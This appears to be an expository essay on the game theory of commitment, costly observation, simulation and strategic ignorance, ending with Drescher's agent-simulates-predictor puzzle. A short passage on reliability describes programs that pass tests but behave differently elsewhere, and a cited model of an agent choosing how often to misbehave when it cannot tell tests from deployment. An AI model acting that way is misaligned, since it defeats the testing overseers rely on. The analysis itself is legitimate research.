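Randomising doesn't always help the leader. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard models of competing firms, a small observation cost leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't observe the leader's action. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain that the players in these models choose from a continuous range of actions, and that under certain conditions such games have no randomised equilibria.

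The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can see. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, an earlier paper by Morgan and Vardy, compares two kinds of rivalry. When the follower can pay to see how hard the leader has tried, commitment loses all its value, however small the cost. When she can pay to see how well his efforts have turned out, commitment keeps its full value if the cost is small enough. Even if she is sure how hard he tried, she may not know how well it went, so she can still learn something by looking.

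These results protect the stronger driver in chicken less than one might hope. A leader needs the follower to look at his move only if the leader would otherwise want to change it, as in the game of left and right. The weaker driver doesn't want to change his move, and neither does the human who writes 9 in the demand game. If the stronger driver expects the weaker one to go straight, she swerves without checking.

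### Experiments, and a little doubt

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students. A third played with perfect reports, a third with reports that were wrong 1% of the time, and a third with reports that were wrong 10% of the time. Each student played five rounds, always against a different opponent.

With 1% noise, 19 of the 20 leaders went left in the last round. With no noise, only 14 did, and Huck and Müller suspect that the students were bored. With 10% noise, 7 of 20 leaders went left in the first round, which fits Bagwell's prediction better, but by the fifth round 14 did. In an extra ten-round session with 10% noise, 9 of 11 leaders went left at the end. Followers mostly believed the reports, and leaders learned to count on this. In the games with noise, followers went right after a report of "left" in only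 16 of 212 cases.

Experiments with fees have had similar results, according to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer. Commitment kept its value when the fee was low and lost it when the fee was high. They argue that the theoretical results depend on unrealistic certainty. A follower with even slight doubts about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs can gain by looking, and if she looks, commitment benefits the leader. If she has no choice about looking, commitment can benefit him even when she learns nothing. Suppose chance decides whether the follower in the game of left and right sees the leader's move. The leader can safely go left if she sees it at least half the time, because going right would then earn him at most 4.80, the average of 3.20 and 6.40.

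In chicken, a little doubt about the weaker driver can be disastrous for the stronger one. Suppose that one weaker driver in a hundred goes straight whatever he expects the stronger driver to do, and that looking lowers her payoff by 0.05. Because she might meet such a driver, looking is worth at least 0.09 to her whenever she would otherwise go straight, so she never goes straight without looking. The other ninety-nine drivers can work this out, so they all go straight, knowing it is safe. She expects this and swerves without looking.

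This is now the only equilibrium, and she gets −1. If she had been unable to look, there would also have been an equilibrium in which the ninety-nine swerve and she goes straight, which would have given her 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89. Compared with that equilibrium, having the option to look lowers her payoff by almost 2, even though she is free not to use it and never does. The equilibria in which optional simulation does the stronger driver no harm therefore exist only if she is very sure of the other driver, with at most a *c*/9 chance that he will go straight regardless. She could avoid the loss if he were able to see that she hadn't looked, but in this model he can't.

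### What the model assumes, and later work

Kovařík and colleagues assume that only player 1 can simulate, and that simulation is perfectly reliable and reveals how any random choice will turn out. They also assume that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real thing, and that it is the same agent player 1 goes on to meet. This last assumption would fail if a dishonest opponent supplied fake source code or changed the code after sharing it. Finally, they assume that if player 1 simulates, she always plays the best response to what she sees.

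The assumption about random choices matters a good deal. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) instead assume that simulating a robot reveals only the probabilities with which it will act. Every equilibrium of the original game then remains an equilibrium at any positive simulation cost. If player 2 uses a single robot whose probabilities player 1 already expects, player 1 learns nothing by simulating it.

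In the trust game, this kind of simulation is useless. With the payoffs in the 2024 paper, Alice gains 20 or loses 100, so a robot that is honest just over 83% of the time is still worth trusting, and its owner has no reason to make it more honest. But trusting such a robot earns Alice almost nothing on average, which is too little to pay for the simulation, so she won't simulate, and trust collapses as before. Simulation can help again if she can trust the robot with less. This kind of simulation can also do less harm where privacy matters. In the startup example, player 2 could have a robot choose his password at random, and player 1 would learn only that it was random.

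In chicken, the change removes the third equilibrium. Suppose the stronger driver looks nine times in eleven and otherwise goes straight. The weaker driver could send a robot that goes straight one time in ten, which is just enough to make her willing to swerve if she looks, assuming, as the paper does, that she breaks ties in his favour. If she doesn't look, they crash only one time in ten. He would average about −0.26, much better than −1. At any positive cost, only the three original equilibria remain, and she doesn't look in any of them. With a subsidy, she always looks, and he does best with a robot that always goes straight.

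Other work lets both sides simulate. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the players jointly simulate their game before playing it, and the simulated players may do the same, recursively. This is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, and almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what they could secure alone. In chicken, the equilibria include one where both drivers always swerve and another where the stronger driver always gives way. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies players who submit programs that run each other before choosing.

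Reliability is harder to guarantee. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that if a player sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program can behave differently on every other input without being caught. Testing therefore deters bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real situation.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers an agent that can't tell tests from deployment, so it has to misbehave equally often in both. It gets 10 for an action that is bad for the tester and 1 for a good one, but if it acts badly in a test, it gets 0 and the tester never deploys it. The agent does best to misbehave four times in nine if there is one test, and never if there are nine or more.

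The tester in this example follows a fixed rule, and the agent gives way. The simulators in the 2023 and 2024 papers always best-respond, which Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation in the 2023 paper. Neither model covers a driver who looks, sees that the other driver has thrown away his steering wheel, and goes straight anyway.

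## Why a refusal to look must be visible to the opponent

In the model just described, the weaker driver never finds out whether the stronger one has looked, so whether she actually looks can't affect what he does. Declining to look can help her only if he learns of it before he chooses.

A demand game over 100 points shows why a refusal to look must be visible. The first mover names his demand, and the second mover can see it before she names hers, which puts her in the stronger agent's position.

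### A secret refusal

Suppose she secretly decides not to look and asks for *x*. If his demand leaves at least *x*, she gets *x*, and otherwise she gets nothing. If she had looked and asked for whatever he left, she would have got more, unless he left exactly *x* or nothing, in which case she would have got the same. In game theory terms, looking weakly dominates not looking.

The first mover can follow this argument too. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) shows that if she avoids weakly dominated strategies and he knows it, he asks for 99 or 100 and she gets at most 1. This holds whether she decides to look before or after he names his demand, as long as he can't see her decision.

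In another equilibrium, she doesn't look and both ask for 50. She has nothing to gain by looking because she is certain that he will ask for 50. But the slightest chance of a different demand would give her a reason to look, and he has to trust that she won't. Suppose he thinks she looks with probability *p* and otherwise asks for 50. Asking for 99 brings him 99*p* on average, while asking for 50 guarantees him 50, so he asks for 99 if *p* is above 50/99, just over one half.

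### A public refusal

Now suppose he sees her decide whether to look before he names his demand, and she can't change her decision. If she has refused to look, she can't fit her demand to his, so the game is the same as if they named their demands at the same time. Any two demands that add up to 100 then form an equilibrium, including 99 for him and 1 for her. Poulsen and Roos assume that the players settle on an even split, which is the natural choice. On that assumption, she gets 50 by refusing and at most 1 by looking.

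A reviewer of their paper pointed out that a weaker assumption is enough. As long as the players reach some equilibrium that gives her at least 1, refusing is no worse for her than looking. Refusing is still risky, because if both players expect the larger share, their demands clash and both get nothing, whereas a second mover who looks can always avoid a clash.

Chicken is less favourable to the player who refuses, because in its only symmetric equilibrium both drivers randomise. If the stronger driver publicly refuses to look, they play the ordinary game, where she gets 1, −0.1 or −1 depending on the equilibrium. She would also get −1 by always looking and giving way, so refusing can't lower her equilibrium payoff. But nothing determines which equilibrium the drivers play, and they may crash if they expect different ones.

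### An experiment with the demand game

Poulsen and Roos had 254 students play the demand game in Copenhagen in 2006 and published the results as *Do people make strategic commitments?* (2010). Each student kept the same role for 15 rounds and faced a randomly chosen opponent each round. After every round, both players learned the two demands and whether the second mover had looked. The students earned about $3.60 for every 100 points.

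They played one of four versions. The table shows how often second movers declined to look and how many points they earned on average. The last column combines those who looked with those who didn't.

| Version | Students | Did not look | Earnings without looking | Earnings after looking | All second movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second mover always sees the demand | 74 | – | – | 34.6 | 34.6 |
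| Second mover chooses, and first mover knows her choice | 72 | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 | 41.9 |
| Second mover chooses secretly, before the demand | 44 | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 | 31.5 |
| Second mover chooses secretly, after the demand | 64 | 11.2% | 25.9 | 34.6 | 33.6 |

When the choice of whether to look was visible, the share of second movers who declined to look rose from under 40% at the start to over 85% towards the end. When the choice was secret, the share settled at around 10%.

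Comparing lookers with non-lookers could be misleading, since different kinds of people may have made the two choices. The last column avoids this problem. On average, second movers earned about 7 more points per round when they could publicly refuse to look than when they always saw the demand. Being able to refuse secretly did not help them, and their average was slightly lower than when they always saw the demand.

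Public refusals worked because both players thought of the same number, 50. Second movers refused in 382 of the 540 meetings where their choice was visible. First movers then asked for exactly 50 in 90% of cases, and second movers in 88%. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), an earlier write-up of the experiment, reports that 93% of these meetings ended in agreement. Poulsen also looked for signs that first movers resented the refusal and punished it with an excessive demand, but they asked for more than 50 in only 5 of the 382 cases.

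Players who secretly chose not to look also tended to ask for half, but first movers who didn't know this asked for about 60 of the 100 points. Their demands often clashed, and in the version where the secret choice came earlier, the two players together earned only 45 points.

The second movers who looked earned about 31 to 35 points, while theory predicts 1 at most. They did better because they were willing to reject a greedy demand by asking for more than was left, which gave both players nothing. In the version where second movers always saw the demand, about 22% rejected a demand of 65 and 70% rejected a demand of 80. Because of this risk, the most profitable demand against somebody who had publicly chosen to look was 65, far below 99, according to Poulsen's calculation.

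An agent that always picks its best response would accept 1 point, and an opponent who knew this would have no reason to stop at 65. The experiment therefore probably understates what such an agent could gain from a believable refusal. Rejections also explain why refusals to look didn't reduce the first movers' earnings. First movers averaged 46.1 points when the second mover publicly refused to look and 45.9 when she chose to look, because rejections cancelled out what they gained from higher demands.

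Poulsen suggests that second movers took so long to stop looking because they were used to treating information as useful, which it nearly always is in daily life, and had to unlearn the habit. Those who had earned more in earlier rounds without looking were more likely to refuse again. The lesson may be harder to learn in a more complicated game. Poulsen and Roos mention an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann with two competing firms, in which many subjects kept waiting to see their rival's output, although producing first was always better for them.

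In a more recent experiment, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, showed pairs of participants two games and let each participant choose whether to learn which one they were about to play. Each was told the other's choice before play began. The participants seem to have understood that forgoing the information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and they tended to forgo it where theory predicts they should. However, they were turning down information about the rules, not about the other player's move.

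### Experiments with the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is a closer test of whether people give way to a commitment. *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2006) reports an experiment in which the responder set the smallest offer he would accept. The proposer chose whether to see this minimum, for free, before making her offer. The two decided at the same time, so the responder couldn't react to a refusal to look.

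In theory, the responder sets a very high minimum, and the proposer looks and meets it. Responders set higher minimums than in a version where proposers couldn't see them, but the increase was much smaller than predicted. About a third of proposers stayed uninformed and offered half, according to a later summary in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011). Most of those who looked met the minimum only if it was half or less.

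The option to look therefore cost proposers only a little on average. Poulsen and Tan (2004), in the working paper that preceded the article, add that the option also increased waste, since more of the money went to nobody. Proposers who looked and refused to meet a high minimum protected themselves differently from those who didn't look, because they held out knowing exactly what giving way would earn them.

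The share of proposers who looked rose over time, as one would expect when refusals are secret. A single proposer gains by looking, because her own decision doesn't affect the minimum she faces. But the more proposers look, the more responders gain by setting high minimums. *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (2007) models this as an evolutionary process. The cheaper and more reliable the information about responders' minimums, the larger the share responders end up with, so in the long run the information hurts proposers as a group.

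Conrads and Irlenbusch studied a different kind of ignorance, in which the proposer may not know how her offer affects the responder. She chooses between two offers, one of which always pays her more (6 euros). A coin toss determines whether that offer is also the better one for the responder or leaves him only 1 euro. The responder always knows which, and if he rejects the offer, both get nothing. Each of the 592 participants played once. The table shows how many responders accepted 6 euros for the proposer and 1 euro for themselves.

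| What the responder knew about the proposer | Accepted |
|---|---|
| She had no choice and knew the effect on him | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| She had no choice and didn't know the effect | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| She chose to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| She chose not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| She tried to find out and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| She didn't know, but might have tried to find out | 21 of 31 (68%) |
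| She could have found out, but he couldn't tell whether she had | 8 of 16 (50%) |

When responders could see the choice, 24% of proposers chose to stay ignorant, compared with 12% when responders couldn't see it. Visible ignorance seems to have helped these proposers, although the numbers are small. The difference between 58% and 40% could easily be due to chance, and the difference between 68% and 40% is borderline.

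Ignorance works here as an excuse. A responder is less inclined to punish a proposer who couldn't have known that her offer would hurt him, and he is most forgiving if her ignorance might not be her fault. In the demand game, it makes no difference to the first mover why the second mover can't see his demand. If he asks for 99, he is relying on her to see the demand and give way.

*Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency* (Gehrig, Güth and Levinský, 2003) reports a related experiment in which proposers could buy information about what the responder would get by rejecting the offer. Responders accepted more often when they could see whether the proposer had bought the information. Proposers also bought more information than was worthwhile for them.

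### Being informed and being thought to be informed

Economists usually show that information can hurt a player by comparing a game in which she has it with one in which she doesn't. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the two games differ in more than her information, because in the first the other players also know that she is informed. He puts both cases into a single larger game, where her information can increase while everyone else's stays the same, and proves that she can't then be worse off in equilibrium.

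As with the prize under a cup, information can't hurt her if the other players can't tell whether she has it. They must behave the same way whether or not she is informed, so she can always ignore what she has learned and do as well as if she had never learned it.

Osborne's game from the first section shows how the two effects come apart. There, Player 2 bets if informed about the state of the world and plays safe if not, while Player 1 has to choose between trust and caution. Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2 is informed with probability *p*. Trusting then pays Player 1 an average of 2(1 − *p*), and being cautious pays 1, so Player 1 trusts if *p* is below one half. Player 2's payoffs are these:

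| Player 1's belief | Player 2 is informed | Player 2 is not informed |
|---|---|---|
| *p* below one half, so Player 1 trusts | 3 | 2 |
| *p* above one half, so Player 1 is cautious | 1.5 | 1 |

Whatever Player 1 believes, Player 2 does better with the information than without it, but Player 2 gains more from being believed ignorant than from being informed. Player 2 therefore does best when it has the information and Player 1 thinks it doesn't, which gives Player 1 reason to doubt any claim of ignorance.

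An outsider can use these effects to influence a game's outcome. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir consider a "maven" who knows something relevant to a game others are playing, and ask which outcomes the maven can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. In Osborne's game, for example, a maven could make both players worse off by telling Player 2 the state while Player 1 watches.

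Some conflict of interest is necessary for this sort of harm. *Positive value of information in games* describes a class of games in which more information benefits every player. In these games, once the players have the information, a single combination of payoffs is best for all of them. In the demand game, by contrast, any gain for one player beyond an agreed split is a loss for the other.

In *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, Taneva and Wiseman (2025) build public refusal into a general model. Before playing, each player openly and irrevocably chooses to look at or ignore a private message. They point out that if the others couldn't see this choice, looking would be weakly dominant, as in the demand game.

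The main example is an auction to supply an agency with internet access. The agency needs one of two systems, each equally likely, and publishes a report that lets the bidders work out which one it needs. A small company can invest in one of the systems before bidding, or not invest and bid high. A large company only chooses whether to bid high or low. The small company's payoff is listed first.

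| | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| **Small company invests in the right system** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Small company doesn't invest** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Small company invests in the wrong system** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If both companies read the report, the small one does best to invest in the right system whatever its rival does. The large one therefore bids low, and each gets 1. If the small company hasn't read the report, an investment is as likely to be wrong as right. Investing then brings it an average of 1.5 if the large company bids high and −0.5 if it bids low, while not investing brings 2 or 0, so it does better not to invest. If the large company knows this, it bids high, and each gets 2. The small company could show that it hasn't read the report by handing in its bid before the agency publishes the report. If it left the report unread in private,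 the large company would still bid low and the small one would get 0.

The agency wanted low bids and the right system, and it gets neither. Taneva and Wiseman study how an agency that foresaw this would change its report. It could make reading more rewarding, or it could give the other players information that leads them to respond more harshly to a refusal. The freedom to refuse can therefore leave all the players worse off than if they had been forced to look, even if whoever supplies the information wants them to do as well as possible.

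In an earlier version of the paper, Taneva and Wiseman list other situations in which people gain from public ignorance. A buyer in a strong bargaining position may commit not to find out what a supplier privately knows, because the supplier would otherwise be afraid to invest in the relationship. A refusal can also be partial, as when a company limits how much it can see of its employees' individual test results so that they are more willing to take training courses.

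### Proving that one has not looked

In the Copenhagen experiment, the laboratory's software kept the demand off the second mover's screen and told the first mover so, which meant the students didn't have to prove they hadn't seen it. Poulsen deliberately left open how players could arrange this without the software. He mentions delegates, contracts with third parties and an inability to receive information, and he warns that a contract can lose its force if the parties can renegotiate it.

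A player's claim that she hasn't looked is weak evidence, because she wants her opponent to believe it whether or not it is true. Once he believes her, she also has some reason to look. In the experiment, a second mover who publicly refused to look, then secretly looked and asked for what was left, would have averaged about 50.4 points instead of 46.3. The gain is small, but it is enough to give her opponent reason to doubt a promise not to look.

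One remedy is to put the information out of reach. Somebody who receives the opponent's choice in a sealed envelope can hand it back unopened. Showing that one hasn't run a program is harder, because anyone who has held the code may have kept a copy and run it without leaving a mark on the original. The weaker agent can't be relied on to keep its code secret either. An agent that has written down 9 wants its opponent to foresee the 9, so it has a strong reason to publish its code or announce its number. The stronger agent would have to show that it can't receive such messages, like Schelling's bargainer who gets no mail.

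The small company in the auction could prove its ignorance by bidding early. This works less well for an agent that predicts, because it may be able to compute its opponent's decision before the opponent has made it. To prove its ignorance, it would have to act before it had learned enough about the opponent to make a prediction. If it shows the opponent a final choice made that early, it has committed first, and its ignorance no longer contributes to the result.

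Alternatively, the stronger agent could send a delegate that can't simulate anyone. Poulsen describes an ultimatum experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which the responders' share of the money rose from 39.2% to 48.8% when they hired delegates under pay schemes that the proposers could see. However, these delegates knew what the proposer had offered. They helped because responders could pay them more for getting a larger share, which gave them a reason to reject low offers.

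Using an ignorant delegate raises another difficulty, because the stronger agent can use what it knows about the opponent to choose the delegate. Suppose the stronger agent simulates its opponent, sees that it will write 9, and then sends a delegate that always writes 1. The delegate knows nothing about the opponent, but the opponent's 9 has still led the stronger agent to settle for 1. To be convincing, the stronger agent would have to choose the delegate and its instructions before it could predict the opponent, and be unable to replace the delegate afterwards.

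If the stronger agent is a program, it could let the weaker agent inspect its code. The weaker agent can't compute what the program will do, but it may be able to check something simpler, such as whether the program ever receives the weaker agent's code as an input. An auditor both sides trust could check this too. Whoever checks would still need to know that the program they inspected is the one that will play, and that nobody has run a simulation elsewhere and passed on the result. Testing the program on examples isn't enough, because it might behave differently on others.

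Even if the stronger agent is truly unable to run its opponent's code, that may not protect it, because an imperfect prediction can still hurt it. If 10 units are at stake and the weaker agent is choosing between writing 5 and writing 9, it does better with 9 as long as the stronger agent guesses correctly more than 5/9 of the time, or about 56%. A capable agent might reach that level by knowing its opponent's history or by thinking about how such an opponent would reason. It can do this privately, without using any code, and may find it hard to stop.

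Only guesses that depend on what this particular opponent has chosen cause the problem. If the stronger agent knows only that most people ask for half, an opponent who asks for 9 can't influence its demand, and the two demands clash. So the agent can know about people in general, but it has to show that its choice won't vary with this opponent's choice, which is much harder to check than whether it has opened a file.

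However, the proof doesn't always have to be complete. In chicken, suppose the weaker driver expects the stronger one to go straight if she hasn't looked. He then swerves if he puts the probability that she has looked below 9/11, the same threshold as in the equilibrium with costly looking. A one-in-five chance that she hasn't looked is enough to deter him, because a crash is so bad for him. In the demand game over 100 points, he would need to think there was nearly a 50% chance that she hadn't looked.

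This calculation depends on what he expects her to do if she hasn't looked. Suppose he expects her to randomise and go straight one time in ten. If he were certain she hadn't looked, swerving and going straight would be equally good for him, and any chance that she has looked makes going straight better. Evidence that she hasn't looked helps her only if he also expects her to go straight without looking.

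## The agent-simulates-predictor puzzle

In the games so far, the weaker agent profits from the stronger agent's ability to predict. Decision theorists have also studied a case in which the weaker agent is a predictor that has nothing to gain and only tries to predict the stronger agent correctly. The stronger agent still loses a large sum because it can simulate the predictor.

### Newcomb's problem

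The puzzle is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the original, a small box holds $1,000, and a large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the large box alone or both boxes. A highly accurate predictor has already forecast your choice, and has put the million in the large box only if it expected you to take only the large box. You know all this, but you don't know what the predictor forecast.

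| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the large box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out Nozick's two arguments. If you take both boxes, the predictor has most likely foreseen it and left the large box empty, so you should take one. But the money is already in the large box or it isn't, and taking both pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, so you should take both.

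Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because it judges an action by the payoff you would expect on learning that you had taken it. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, taking one box yields 1,000,000*q* on average and taking both yields 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *q*), so one box is better whenever *q* is above 50.05%. Causal decision theory counts only what an action would cause, and recommends taking both. Updateless decision theory usually recommends one box, because the predictor fills the large box for agents whose policy is to take only that box.

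*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that you need ample time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes. Thinking before then might causally influence the prediction, and causal and evidential decision theory might no longer disagree.

### Drescher's variant

Gary Drescher proposed the agent-simulates-predictor problem in April 2010, and Slepnev (2011) published it with his permission in *Example decision theory problem*. Drescher commented there that Wei Dai and others had already discussed versions of the prisoner's dilemma with a similar difficulty, and that he had distilled that difficulty into this problem.

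In Drescher's version, the predictor can't simulate the agent in detail. It knows only which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power the agent has. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can run the predictor's program in full. Despite its name, the predictor is therefore the weaker agent of the two. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor and learns whether the large box is full.
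2. The probability that it is full is now either 1 or 0. A probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever else one supposes, so it is the same whether the agent supposes that it will take one box or both.
3. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't run the agent, but it knows that the agent will simulate it and how the agent will reason afterwards. It concludes that the agent will take both, and leaves the large box empty.
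5. The agent's simulation shows that the large box is empty. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A less powerful agent with the same decision theory couldn't run the predictor. It would take one box, and because the predictor would expect this, the agent would get the million. The stronger agent gets $999,000 less because it can run the predictor.

The problem is consistent, though one reader of Slepnev's post thought it contradicted itself. The reader objected that the predictor foresees the agent's choice while the agent treats the prediction as independent of that choice. The predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, and the agent does. The prediction depends on how the agent reasons, but once the agent knows the prediction, it ignores this dependence when choosing.

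An agent that has run the predictor is much like someone who can see into the large box. It also can't use a well-known argument for taking one box. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, argues that a reliable predictor would need to simulate you in such detail that the simulation amounts to another copy of you. You might then be that copy, in which case your decision causally affects what the predictor does. Drescher's predictor relies on general knowledge instead of such a copy, so the agent has no reason to wonder whether it is inside the predictor's simulation.

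### A formal model

Slepnev found a precise version of "knowing in general how an agent reasons", in which both sides search for mathematical proofs. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (LaVictoire, 2015) presents a model of this kind and a companion case in which the agent gets the million.

The model uses two systems of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. If a program stops with a certain output, PA can prove that it does. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger. It proves everything PA proves, and also that PA is sound, meaning that what PA proves about numbers is true. PA can't prove its own soundness or that ZFC is consistent, meaning free of contradictions.

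Let A be the agent's choice, with 1 for one box and 2 for both, and let U be the money it gets. The agent has the programs of both players. It first looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, such as a proof of "if A = 2, then U = $1,001,000". As soon as it finds one, it takes that action. If there is none, it repeats the search for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. If every search fails, it takes both boxes.

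This way of choosing looks unsafe, because in logic an "if" statement with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. If the agent is going to take both boxes, then "if A = 1, then U = $5" is true. *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, which describes an early agent of this kind, explains why it doesn't fall for imaginary riches. The agent acts on the theorem with the highest payoff, and by doing so makes its premise true, so the payoff must be real unless the axioms are inconsistent. (False premises can still make the action it rejects look worse than it is, which becomes important below.)

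LaVictoire's two cases both rest on a lemma. Suppose a program always returns 1 or 2, and ZFC has a short proof that it does so within *N* steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that

$$A = 1 \iff \text{PA proves that } A = 1,$$

where "short" means a length of about log *N*. Reading from right to left, the statement holds because PA is sound, which is a theorem of ZFC. Reading from left to right, it holds because the program stops after a limited number of steps, so PA can write out the whole run. That PA proof may be enormous, but the ZFC proof only has to show that it exists.

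**The agent trusts the predictor.** In the companion case, the agent searches only ZFC proofs up to length *N*. The predictor searches PA proofs, with no limit on length, until it finds one that settles what the agent will do. The predictor fills the large box if it proves that the agent takes one box, and leaves the box empty if it proves the opposite or finds no proof.

By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that if the agent takes one box, PA proves that it does. The predictor would then find the PA proof and fill the box, so ZFC also has a short proof of "if A = 1, then U = $1,000,000", which the agent can find. It won't find a proof of anything better, or a proof that taking both pays $1,000,000, because acting on either would show that ZFC is inconsistent. The agent therefore takes one box. Since its search was limited, PA can verify every step, and the predictor fills the box.

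**The agent simulates the predictor.** Now the two sides swap methods. The predictor searches only ZFC proofs up to length *N*, and the agent searches all PA proofs. The lemma now applies to the predictor, whose search is the limited one. Using it, the predictor can prove what the agent will do by considering both possible predictions:

- If the large box is full, PA can prove it by tracing the predictor's search. The agent then finds a proof that taking both pays $1,001,000. It can't find a proof that one box pays as much, because PA is sound. It takes both.
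- If the large box is empty, PA can prove that too. The agent finds a proof that taking both pays $1,000 and no proof that either action pays more. It takes both.

The agent takes both boxes in either case, and all of this has a quick proof in ZFC. The predictor finds the proof within its limit and leaves the large box empty, without having to run the agent.

| Case | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
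|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC proofs up to length *N* | All PA proofs | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length *N* | Both boxes | $1,000 |

### More computing power, weaker axioms

In the case where the agent loses the million, it has more computing power than the predictor but weaker axioms. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes this as the standard setup for agents that reason by proof. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor to the end and see its output, while the predictor's stronger axioms let it draw conclusions about a program it could never run.

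An agent limited to PA can't follow the predictor's proof because that proof depends on the soundness of PA. The agent also can't prove what it is about to do. If PA proved that the agent takes both boxes, it would also prove "if A = 1, then U = $1,001,000", because the premise would be false. The agent would find that proof and take one box, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

The human who writes 9 in the demand game likewise relies on a general fact about an opponent they could never simulate.

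A reader pointed out that the PA proofs grow faster than LaVictoire had assumed in his post, so the result might depend on the limit *N*. An idealised variant removes length limits by giving both sides oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no ordinary program can. A halting oracle tells whether a program will ever stop, so its owner can learn at once whether any ZFC proof of a statement exists. A second-level oracle does the same for programs that themselves use a halting oracle. The owner of the second-level oracle searches all proofs from PA plus every true statement of a certain simple kind, such as "this program never stops".

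As before, the agent gets the million if it has the halting oracle and ZFC while the predictor has the second-level oracle, and it gets $1,000 if they swap. After the swap, the agent gets only $1,000 because it can work out the prediction while the predictor can still prove how the agent will respond. The predictor running out of time isn't the cause, since it can search every ZFC proof.

### How it differs from chicken

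The prediction works like the weaker driver's commitment to go straight, since it is fixed and known before the stronger agent acts. But the weaker driver commits in order to make the other driver swerve, whereas the predictor aims only to be accurate, so the agent loses $999,000 without anyone trying to exploit it.

The payoffs are closer to those of the prisoner's dilemma, because taking both boxes is a dominant strategy. The predictor therefore cannot influence the agent's choice, unlike the weaker driver. If the predictor gets a payoff of 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong, it leaves the box empty, because an agent that always picks its best response will take both boxes.

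Simulating the predictor therefore makes no difference to an agent that follows causal decision theory, since it would have taken both boxes and got $1,000 anyway. Simulating hurts an agent that would otherwise have taken one box because it saw a connection between its own choice and the prediction. Once it knows the prediction, it no longer has a reason to act on that connection.

Secretly refusing to simulate wouldn't help the agent, just as secretly refusing to look didn't help in the demand game. The predictor decides based on what it knows about this kind of agent. If it believes that such agents simulate their predictors, it leaves the box empty even for one that doesn't. An agent avoids this problem if the predictor knows that the agent's design or lack of computing power keeps it from simulating.

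### Is the problem fair?

No decision theory can do well on every imaginable problem. For example, someone could give a prize only to those who choose the first option in alphabetical order because it comes first. Leong (2019), in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, asks whether Drescher's problem is unfair in the same way. He starts from a test in the paper that introduced functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. Under this test, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's decision or predictions of it, not on how the agent reaches that decision.

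Newcomb's problem passes the test because its predictor responds only to how many boxes you take. Drescher's problem seems to fail because his predictor can follow only sufficiently simple reasoning, so two agents that both take one box may find different amounts in it. An agent that chose by a short argument gets the million, while one that first simulated the predictor, and then took one box for a reason too complicated for the predictor to foresee, may get nothing.

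One person replied to Leong that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that Drescher's captures something about bargaining. They thought it was a distillation of the 9-to-1 demand game, which they believed they had invented and Soares and Fallenstein had credited to the wrong person. Leong answered that real life can be unfair too, and compared the problem to games in which players who become too rational give the others a reason to eliminate them. He used "fair" more narrowly, for problems that belong to a class in which one algorithm can get the best possible result every time.

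The same person argued that doing well here need not mean doing badly elsewhere. If one decision theory does well on problems like Drescher's and another does well on the rest, a combined theory could first identify the problem and then apply whichever theory suits it. But the predictor has to predict the combined theory, including the part that identifies the problem. If the agent recognises the problem only after a long calculation that the predictor can't follow, it has already lost the million.

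Another participant had precisely defined three classes of fair problems for updateless agents and couldn't fit Drescher's problem into any of them. The classes involve decision trees with a single player, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. None covers ordinary programs, which take time to compute their answers.

One way to extend the idea of fairness is to treat running time as part of what an agent does. A predictor might simulate the agent for *N* steps and assume it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. The payoff then depends on the agent's answer and how quickly the agent gives it, and giving the same answer sooner never hurts. A program can control its running time as well as its output, so an agent could in principle choose to answer quickly.

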